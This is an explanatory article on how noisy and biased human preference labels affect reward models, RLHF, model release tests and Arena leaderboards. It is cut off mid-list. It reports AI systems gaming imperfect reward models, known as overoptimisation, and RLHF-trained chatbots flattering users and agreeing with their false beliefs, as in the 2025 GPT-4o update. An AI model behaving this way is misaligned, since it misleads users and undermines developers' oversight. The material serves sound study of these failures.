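Suppose that each label has a probability ε of flipping for reasons unrelated to the answers, such as a misclick. The dataset can then name answer A as the winner in two ways. Either the rater prefers A and the label stays, or the rater prefers B and the label flips. With σ for the Bradley-Terry curve,

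P(dataset names A) = (1 − ε) × σ(gap) + ε × (1 − σ(gap)) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × σ(gap)

When response A is better by 2 points, raters prefer it 88% of the time. If 20% of labels flip, A wins 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 73% of the time in the dataset. A reward model that doesn't account for the flips learns a gap of about 1 point, the gap that would produce a 73% win rate.

| True gap | Learned gap, 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
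|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.39 |

The reward model still scores the better answer higher as long as ε, the share of flipped labels, is below one half. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it the model learns the reverse order. Label noise shrinks large reward gaps the most. With 20% of labels flipped, a perfect answer loses a fifth of its comparisons with a terrible one, so no learned gap can exceed 1.39.

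Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so with unlimited data, randomly flipped ratings would not change which output it picks. Reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between scores, which these flips shrink. Smaller gaps change the model less, though a developer can partly compensate by giving the reward more weight.

Real datasets are limited, so flipped labels make the better answer harder to identify. Flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the better answer's lead over 50% by 1 − 2ε. For close pairs, a developer then needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons to find the better answer equally reliably. This works out to 2.8 times as many with 20% of labels flipped, 6 times with 30%, 25 times with 40% and 100 times with 45%.

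### Shared errors change the order

Suppose raters unknowingly add 0.8 points to the longer of two answers. If the longer answer is really worse by 0.5 points, it looks better by 0.3. Raters then pick it 57% of the time instead of 38%, and the reward model learns to score it 0.3 points higher than the shorter answer.

More data only increases the reward model's confidence in the wrong order, just as adding biased raters makes a majority vote more likely to be wrong. Randomly flipping labels wouldn't correct the order either. Flipping 20% of them would shrink the learned gap from 0.3 to 0.18, still in favour of the wrong answer.

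A reward model with a 0.8-point bias toward longer answers will still rank the shorter answer higher when it is better by a full point. A developer who checks the model on obvious examples may therefore miss the bias.

### What happens to a reward model when labels are flipped

Wu tested the effect of wrong labels by randomly flipping some of the labels on the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF. Wu trained versions of two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion), with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels flipped, then tested them on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels.

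The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. The flip formula predicts halving at 25% for very close pairs and about 20% for a gap of 2, so its predictions fall between the two results. Gemma's figure is less certain because it comes from a curve fitted between 30% and 50%, where Wu took no measurements.

Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the reward model agrees with the label, changed much less. The table shows the results for DeBERTa.

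| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

With 10% of labels flipped, the ranking changed on 11% of pairs but accuracy fell by less than a point. That means about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right, so the changes almost cancelled out. A developer who monitors only accuracy would probably not notice. Wu found that statistical tests could detect the damage, but only with several trained models or a reward model known to be clean.

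HH-RLHF already contained errors before its labels were flipped. In a separate study by Wu, 50 human raters agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time.

As more labels were randomly flipped, the scores depended more on length, an effect the formula doesn't predict. The correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. With 50% flipped, when the labels carried no information, the rank correlation reached 0.39. A reward model that has learned little about quality may therefore still consistently favour long answers.

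### Wrong labels on close pairs

Wu also chose which labels to flip, keeping the total at 30%. Flipping labels on the clearest pairs left the signal largely intact, and DeBERTa ranked 23% of test pairs differently from the clean model. Flipping labels on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models. DeBERTa then ranked 40% of test pairs differently, almost as many as when Wu flipped half the labels at random.

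This is surprising, because a wrong label on a clear pair produces a larger penalty in training than one on a close pair. Wu attributes this to reward models learning disproportionately from close pairs, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Wu reversed every one of the closest pairs. Raters do make more mistakes on close pairs, but when they find two answers hard to tell apart, they will be wrong only about half the time. A shared bias can come closer to what Wu tested. If raters always favour length, they can reverse most of the close pairs in which the shorter answer is better. The experiment is therefore better evidence about shared error than about carelessness.

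Doing well on close pairs isn't enough for good training either. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained language models with labels that showed which of two preferences was stronger. One version gave every preference equal weight. Its accuracy on new preferences was about 8 percentage points higher than that of the best standard method, but it improved on weak preferences while getting worse on strong ones. Another version, which saw strong preferences more often, was less accurate overall but wrote better answers.

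### Rising scores without better answers

Wu tested whether the damage affected which answers were selected by having a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each version of the reward model then selected the answer it scored highest from sets of 1 to 64 candidates, and the clean reward model scored the selected answers.

With clean labels, choosing from 64 answers raised this measure of quality by 0.335 points. The gain shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, and at 50% it was about zero, no better than picking at random. Yet with every reward model, including the one trained on meaningless labels, the winners' scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew, which is another example of the winner's curse.

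An important weakness of the test is that it used the clean reward model, not people, as its standard of quality, so the clean model was in effect scoring its own selections. Any bias that HH-RLHF's raters shared, such as a preference for longer answers, was also part of that standard. The test measures how much random flips add to the existing errors, but not how good the selected answers were.

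### How much noise trained models tolerate

In earlier work, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the effect on models trained with DPO, which learns directly from comparisons. They tested a 770-million-parameter language model that summarised Reddit posts or answered users, with a large reward model as the standard of quality. They added three kinds of error to the labels: uniform flips, flips more likely on close pairs, and normally distributed errors in each answer's score.

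The researchers measured how often the trained model's answers beat those it gave before training. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising that share by 10 percentage points lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model with 45% of labels wrong, but made it worse with 50% wrong.

This pattern fits the flip formula, which implies that the amount of data needed rises slowly at first and then steeply as the error rate grows. Error rates in real datasets may not be far from the steep part. Yang Gao and colleagues cite an estimate that 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' choices are wrong.

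They also found that the three kinds of error did similar harm when they occurred at the same rate, and concluded that the rate matters more than the type. But all three were random and did not favour long, confident or agreeable answers, so a developer whose raters share a bias shouldn't take reassurance from this finding.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that wrong answers in the training data harm mathematics training. A program rewarded a model for matching recorded answers, and performance was measurably worse even when 20% to 30% of those answers were wrong. When all of them were wrong, accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, was 11.4% lower than after training on clean data.

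These were answer keys, not human ratings, and the difference may matter because a wrong key rewards the same mistake every time the model attempts the question. Wrong labels on many separate comparisons can partly cancel out.

### Overoptimisation

Training can go wrong even when no label is flipped. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their standard of quality. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one, and the team trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then used the smaller models' scores to improve a language model's answers and tracked how the original reward model scored those answers.

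At first both scores rose. After a while the smaller reward model's score kept rising while the standard's score fell, which is known as overoptimisation. Simple formulas described the standard's score:

gain from best-of-N selection = d × (α − β × d)

gain from reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard statistical measure of how far the outputs have moved from the original model's. The constant α describes the early benefit, and β describes how quickly it fades. The gain from best-of-N selection peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Because d grows slowly with N, from 2.4 for 1,000 candidates to 3.2 for 60,000, reaching these distances can take a very large number of candidates.

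Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality took longer to decline. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. Using a larger language model didn't make quality peak much earlier.

Random, normally distributed errors only slow the rise in quality, so they can't explain the decline. Leo Gao and colleagues mainly attribute it to features that mislead the reward model. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. Training a model on those scores then produces answers far longer than any in the comparisons, where extra length no longer helps.

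The researchers note that their study leaves out a second source of overoptimisation, the mismatch between the labels and what people really want. If raters are biased, a model's true quality could start to fall while the raters' approval is still rising.

### More data and random noise

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the amount of rating data limits the gain. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

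√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. A developer with few comparisons should therefore stop training earlier, because going further mostly exploits the reward model's mistakes.

They tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. Even when the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, which made 33.6% of them wrong, the best gain grew with the amount of data as the formula predicts. For the two smaller of the three reward models, the formula explained 95% to 96% of the variation with noisy labels, compared with 99% with clean ones. This shows that more data kept helping in much the same way, although the noise may still have done harm.

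A rough calculation suggests why moderate random noise does so little harm in a large dataset. By the earlier rule for close pairs, 300,000 labels with 20% flipped are about as informative as 108,000 clean ones. This lowers the square root of log M only from 3.6 to 3.4. With 45% flipped, they are about as informative as 3,000 clean labels, and the square root falls to 2.8.

In this study, as in Wu's test, about a third of the labels were wrong, and the errors fell mostly on close pairs. Yet they did far less damage, probably because Bradley-Terry noise makes a close pair's label wrong less than half the time. A reward model can therefore still learn from the correct majority among similar pairs. Wu's test had no such majority, because every close pair had the wrong label. The total share of wrong labels is a poor guide to the damage unless we also know where the errors fall.

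### How training amplifies a small bias

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies sycophancy, a shared error common in chatbots, in which the model agrees with a user's false belief instead of correcting it. Raters may prefer an agreeable answer because it seems kinder or because they hold the same false belief.

Their analysis starts from the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model:

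new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(strength × score)

where strength describes how hard training pushes towards high scores. A small difference in scores can therefore become a large difference in behaviour.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief in 20% of its answers, and those answers score 0.3 points higher than answers that correct the belief. Raters with that preference would choose the agreeing answer only 57% of the time. If nothing else affects the scores, training changes the model as follows.

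| Strength of training | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 83% |

Best-of-N selection can amplify the bias even faster because it picks the highest-scoring candidate however small the gap. In the same example, it returns an agreeing answer whenever at least one candidate agrees, which happens 59% of the time with 4 candidates and 97% of the time with 16. Real scores also vary for other reasons, so the effect would usually be weaker.

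Shapira and colleagues then looked for this bias in three public reward models trained on human comparisons. For each question with a false belief attached, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

Best-of-N selection made a separate language model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others. A version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the previous version. Training therefore tends to strengthen whichever behaviour the reward model favours, which isn't always sycophancy.

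Under light training, whichever of the two kinds of answer has the higher average score becomes more common. Under heavy training, the highest-scoring answers matter most, so a few unusually high scores can reverse the result.

The measurement has limits. The researchers told the model to support the user in one set of answers and to put accuracy first in the other, so the two sets may also have differed in warmth, confidence or length. The reward models were also small by current standards, with at most 7 billion parameters. But selection moved in the direction the scores predicted, which is good evidence for the mechanism, and OpenAI also pointed to user feedback when it explained its flattering GPT-4o update.

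Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, as when ChatGPT shows a user two replies. That person is more likely to share the false belief. They did not test this, but a developer could by having the original users and independent raters rate the same pairs of answers.

### Rating and training again

Developers often repeat the process by collecting ratings of the newly trained model's answers, updating the reward model and training the language model again. The new ratings cover the unusual answers that training has started to produce, so raters have a chance to reject the ones that the reward model mistakenly scored highly.

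Under the formula from Leo Gao and colleagues, splitting a given amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds adds β × d × log k to the final quality, if α and β stay the same in every round. Four rounds therefore add twice as much as two. But adding rounds doesn't change the loss from ordinary random error, because that loss is part of α.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter language model. In each round, a larger reward model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions in place of human raters. Overoptimisation decreased over the rounds, but most methods gained little after the third, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

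Wolf and colleagues found that training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones or a sample. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was reliable, though it limited how much the model could improve. When they instead carried the trained model into the next round, it often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

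Restarting matters even more if the raters share a bias, because new ratings from people with the same bias won't correct it. In the earlier example, one round of training at strength 1 raises the share of agreeing answers from 20% to 25%. If each round continues from the last model and the bias stays the same, the share reaches 45% after four rounds and 83% after ten. If each round restarts from the original model, the share stays at 25%.

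Wolf and colleagues couldn't observe this effect, because they measured quality with the same reward model that labelled their data. A developer could look for it by giving the model the same false statements after every round and counting how often it agrees.

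## Choosing which model version to release

Developers usually rely heavily on ratings when deciding whether a new version of a model should replace the current one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed updates to ChatGPT at the time. Staff ran each candidate on test questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and checked that it met safety requirements. Experienced model designers also talked to it to judge how it behaved, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". If the candidate looked promising, the company gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test and studied their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, their choices between side-by-side answers and how they used the product.

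Developers also enter models in public leaderboards. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn visitors' votes into scores.

### How many comparisons a test needs

Suppose a new version gives the better answer to 55% of prompts, and raters pick the better answer 75% of the time, with independent errors. The new version wins a comparison when it is better and the rater is right, or when it is worse and the rater is wrong:

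observed win rate = 0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 52.5%

Like randomly flipped labels in training data, the raters' errors shrink the new version's lead over 50%, here from 5 points to 2.5.

The developer also has to allow for chance. With n independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval reaches about 0.98/√n either side of the observed win rate. It excludes 50% when

n > (0.98 / observed lead)²

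Halving the lead therefore quadruples the number of comparisons, from about 384 with perfect raters to about 1,540.

| Rater accuracy | Observed win rate | Comparisons for the interval to exclude 50% | Comparisons for an 80% chance of excluding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55% | 384 | 785 |
| 90% | 54% | 600 | 1,226 |
| 75% | 52.5% | 1,537 | 3,140 |
| 60% | 51% | 9,604 | 19,622 |

The third column assumes that the observed win rate comes out exactly as expected. In practice it will come out lower about half the time, so a developer who collects 1,537 comparisons has only an even chance of detecting the improvement. The last column is better for planning a test.

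Small preference gaps are common among real models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) looked at pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Arena. In 17.6% of these pairs, the preference margin was 0.10 or less. Detecting a margin that small 90% of the time takes at least 500 judgments.

Thumbs-up votes can require even larger samples, because each user rates only one version, so the developer has to compare two separate groups. If the share of thumbs-up votes rises from 80% to 81%, the developer needs about 12,000 votes on each version before the interval for the difference excludes zero. That is a modest number for a company like OpenAI, which had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 according to its *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, but a small developer may never collect that many.

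### Repeated raters and prompts

These figures assume that every comparison is independent. But a rater who likes short answers will tend to favour the terser version every time, so 77 comparisons from one person contain less information than one comparison each from 77 people. A standard formula from survey research estimates the loss:

effective comparisons = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of comparisons per rater and r is the correlation between two judgements by the same rater. If 20 raters make 77 comparisons each and r is only 0.05, their 1,540 comparisons carry about as much information as 320 independent ones. The developer would need 96 raters making 77 comparisons each, or about 7,400 in total, to match 1,540 independent comparisons.

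Adding raters on the same prompts makes the verdict on each prompt more reliable, but a developer also needs many different prompts to tell how two versions compare in general. Suppose a developer tests two versions on 100 prompts, with so many raters per prompt that the majority is always right. The margin of error on the win rate is still about 10 percentage points either way, because a different 100 prompts could have favored the other version.

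Many visitors to a public site may enter the same prompt. Arena limits how many votes it keeps on its most frequent prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

### Rating only the disputed cases

A developer choosing between two versions can collect fewer ratings by asking people only about cases where the versions behave differently. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a company that did this when choosing between two filters for a workplace chatbot. The filters were meant to block questions that might lead to inappropriate or biased answers.

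Kraus and Kroll ran both filters on 7,795 questions. The stricter filter flagged 1,052 and the more lenient one flagged 87. Their results differed on only 1,011 questions, or 13%, so most ratings of a random sample would not have helped determine which filter was better. The researchers took 50 questions that only the stricter filter had flagged and recruited people who resembled the chatbot's users. The 80 people who passed an attention check each judged ten questions, which gave about 16 ratings per question.

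The raters agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, scoring 0.21 on a measure similar to kappa. On average, though, they leaned towards saying the questions called for a subjective or value-based answer. The researchers therefore recommended the stricter filter.

The ratings don't fully support that choice. People judged whether a question called for a subjective answer, not whether the chatbot should refuse it, and a user might reasonably want help with a question of taste. The sample also left out the 23 questions that only the lenient filter had flagged. More raters would have shown more precisely which questions called for subjective answers, but the company needed to know which ones its users wanted blocked.

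### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In some cases, the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

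Before the launch, the new version generally did well on the test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy in the internal trials. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well.

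The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

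OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to the release process and said it would give more weight to expert trials. It also planned to let some users try certain updates early and give direct feedback.

### What a larger test would have shown

OpenAI did not publish the size of the A/B test or the margin by which users preferred the new version, so chance may have played some part. But its explanation suggests the cause was mainly shared error, in which case a larger test would only have made the mistaken result look more certain.

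Suppose a new version is more agreeable but gives the better answer to only 45% of prompts. Raters pick its answer 90% of the time when that answer is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. They are right in 74% of comparisons, almost as often as the raters in the earlier example, yet the new version wins 62.5% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for its win rate runs from 53% to 72%. With 10,000, the interval narrows to between 61.6% and 63.4%, which makes the developer very confident in the wrong choice.

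The A/B test was an especially weak check on this update because OpenAI had also used thumbs-up data in training. A model that has learned to earn approval tends to do well on a test that measures approval, even if its answers haven't improved.

The expert testers' unease was vague and came from fewer people, so it probably contained more random error. But the testers judged the model's behaviour against OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy, so they were less likely to share the users' bias. A developer can learn more from a small test with different biases than from a larger version of a test it has already run.

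A longer test might also have helped. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A user may enjoy flattery at first but later find it tiresome or harmful, and a single thumbs-up can't capture that change. The problem did become clear within days of the full release, but OpenAI attributes this to early usage, internal signals and user feedback. It doesn't report that users' preferences in the A/B test reversed.

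### Testing many versions on a public leaderboard

A leaderboard gives a developer outside ratings of a model, but the score becomes less trustworthy if the developer tests many versions and releases the one that scores highest. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice on Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on 2 million votes and 243 models. They found that some companies had tested several versions anonymously and that Arena published only the score of the version they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs in that period.

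If all 27 of Meta's versions had been equally good, the winner's curse would still have made the highest score about two standard errors too high on average. A standard error is the typical size of the random error in a score.

Singh and colleagues tried this with real votes. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. On Arena's scale, a 17-point lead means winning about 52.5% of comparisons, the same as in the earlier example. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, so the standard error was about 11 points. With that standard error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high.

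The researchers also entered two versions of a larger model. They scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference as well as luck.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operator, LMArena, disputed several of the findings. It pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores differed by no more than expected. This is right, since two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But it doesn't answer the main criticism, because a developer who picks the highest score benefits from this ordinary noise.

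The size of the benefit is less clear. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions vary. It estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the boost would fade as new votes arrived. This estimate is plausible because the selection formula gives the same result if each score has a standard error of about 5 points.

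LMArena also argued that testing several versions helps developers find their best model. Suppose 27 versions differ in true strength with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each score has a standard error of 11. The top-scoring version will score about 30 points above the average version but be only about 13 points stronger. In this case, private testing both improves the released model and exaggerates its score.

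Singh and several colleagues disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. LMArena denied favouring large companies and said any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed.

### Learning what voters like

Private testing also gives developers data on the prompts that Arena's visitors write. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. When they replaced 70% of a model's training examples with Arena data, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and 500 fixed questions, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

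Meta's Llama 4 entry is a more direct example of designing a model for the voters. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a statement in which LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to optimise for human preference. LMArena then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several versions in private. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and limiting each developer to about three versions at a time. Instead, Arena marks the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until the released version has collected enough new votes. A developer that asks to list a model before its official release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical.

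New votes reduce an overstatement caused by luck. If a score is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes and Arena adds 3,000 more, the combined score will be about 5.5 points too high. Using only the new votes would remove the overstatement on average. Neither approach would correct the score of a model designed to appeal to Arena's voters.

### How few votes can change first place

Even without private testing, first place can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They used an approximation to find the most influential votes, then removed them and recalculated the scores exactly.

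| Source of comparisons | Votes or games removed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human raters | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, the top two models were both versions of GPT-4. The version in second place had lost one comparison to the model ranked 43rd and another to the model ranked 45th. Removing those two comparisons moved it to first place.

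The researchers deliberately searched for votes whose removal would change the leader, and removing two votes at random would almost never have done so. The finding mainly shows that the top two models were almost tied, which is a good reason not to choose a model just because it ranks first. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told The Decoder that people can't assume a model with such a narrow lead will consistently outperform the other models in use.

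Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more stable because it used expert raters and 80 carefully written questions. But MT-bench also compared only six models, and a wider gap between the best two could explain the stability too. The study found no clear evidence that rankings based on AI judges are more or less fragile than those based on human judges.

Random voting does more widespread damage. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users whose voting patterns suggest they choose arbitrarily.

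Next to each model's rank, Arena now also shows the best and worst ranks the model could hold if every score can lie anywhere within its confidence interval. If three models score 1500, 1497 and 1480, each with an interval of 5 points either way, the first two could each be first or second, while the third is clearly third. A developer choosing between the first two would do better to consider cost, speed or safety than a 3-point lead.

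### Correcting the votes for known biases

Arena reports that it had collected more than 82 million votes by mid-2026. With so many votes, random error is smaller in many comparisons, so biases that voters share matter more.

LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the leaderboard, introduced a correction for answer length and formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. The method estimates how much these features help an answer win and adjusts the scores for this. In 2026, Arena found two more biases after it began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

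These corrections work only for biases that someone has noticed and can measure. Correcting for sycophancy, for example, would require a measure of how readily each answer agrees with the user. A correction can also remove credit that a model deserves, since extra length sometimes makes an answer better. The right correction may also differ between tasks. In August 2025, Arena stopped correcting its search leaderboard for style by default, because style affected votes differently there.

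Another approach is to rely less on opinions. In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps. It uses signals such as whether people download the files an agent makes and how often they ask it to try again. These signals also need careful design. Until September 2026, one of them gave a model credit for fixing a mistake after a user corrected it, but no credit for getting the task right the first time.

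## Combining the judgements of several raters

The simplest way to combine several people's judgements of the same two answers is a majority vote. If three raters are each right 75% of the time and err independently, all three are right 42% of the time and exactly two are right another 42% of the time, so the majority is right 84% of the time. With five such raters, the majority is right 90% of the time.

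| Raters | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, with shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 80% |
| 5 | 90% | 81% |
| 9 | 95% | 81% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% |

The last column assumes that on a fifth of the pairs the worse answer has a misleading appeal, such as confident wording, so each rater has only a 25% chance of choosing correctly. On the other pairs each rater is right 87.5% of the time, which keeps a single rater's overall accuracy at 75%. Going from three raters to nine raises the majority's accuracy by about one percentage point. With unlimited raters, the majority would be right on four-fifths of the pairs and wrong on the rest.

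### More items or more raters per item

On a fixed budget, rating each pair three times means rating a third as many pairs. Suppose a developer buys 3,000 ratings from people who are right 75% of the time and make only random errors. Rating 1,000 pairs three times each leaves 16% of the majority labels wrong, while rating 3,000 pairs once each leaves 25% wrong. By the earlier rule for close pairs, the 1,000 labels are about as informative as 473 clean ones, and the 3,000 as 750. More pairs are therefore usually more useful than cleaner labels for training a reward model.

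*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same for tests that rank systems. Rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, looked at a wider range of budgets. The researchers, from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, built a simulator from five sets of human labels. For each simulated item, such as a comment or a conversation, it works as follows:

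1. Draw the probability that a person would choose each label, based on the real data.
2. Draw labels from a group of raters and from model A using those probabilities, so that A imitates people perfectly.
3. Draw labels from model B after mixing some random noise into the probabilities.

The researchers then checked whether a statistical test could detect that A was better. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item.

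The best split depended on the measure used to score the models. One measure, accuracy, uses only the most common label for each item. Another, total variation, uses the share of raters who chose each label, so it distinguishes a 3–2 vote from a unanimous one. The table shows the smallest budget that revealed the difference when B's probabilities were 30% noise, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

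| Labels | Budget, majority label only | Raters per item | Budget, spread of opinion | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 options | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 options | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

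When only the majority label mattered, one or two raters per item worked best in four of the five cases. Extra raters could make the test worse, because a majority vote over many labels also hides the noise in model B. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google's summary of the study, Korn and Welty (2026) say that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that developers often need more than ten. That advice suits a developer who wants to know how opinion divides, but not one who only wants to know which answer most people prefer.

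The very high numbers of raters also depend on the simulation. With 120 raters per comment, a budget of 1,000 ratings covers only eight comments, and with 240 raters per tweet, a budget of 250 covers one. The simulation needs so few items because model B has the same amount of noise on every item. A real model may write better poems and worse legal summaries, which a test with eight prompts could easily miss. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try other kinds of noise or collect new ratings to check their results.

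The simulator also treats every rating as independent, although one person usually rates many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected this by resampling real ratings and keeping track of who gave them. In the toxic comments data, the same people rated whole batches of 20 comments. When the analysis accounted for this, detecting a difference in accuracy took 2,500 ratings instead of 500.

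Their results also weaken the case for using one rater per item when only the majority label matters. One rater worked best for toxic comments, but 40 worked best for chatbot safety and 100 for offensiveness. Rating more items, rather than getting more ratings per item, is a sensible default for finding the majority's choice, but a developer with unusual data should run a small trial first.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

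A majority vote gives careless raters as much influence as careful ones. Giving accurate raters more weight would be better, but measuring their accuracy seems to require knowing the right answers.

In fact, three independent raters can be enough. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* explains that the error rates of two observers can't be estimated from their agreement, but those of three or more can. To see why, suppose each rater has a fixed chance p of being right, whichever answer is better. For any two raters,

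2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

If Ann and Ben agree on 74% of pairs, they could be right 90% and 80% of the time, or 98% and 75%. If Cara also rates the pairs, and agrees with Ann on 66% and with Ben on 62%, only one set of accuracies above 50% fits: 90% for Ann, 80% for Ben and 70% for Cara. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement, so the calculation works only if we assume that raters are mostly right.

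Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a general method for medical records, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient. It has four steps:

1. Guess the right answer to each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Score each rater against those guesses.
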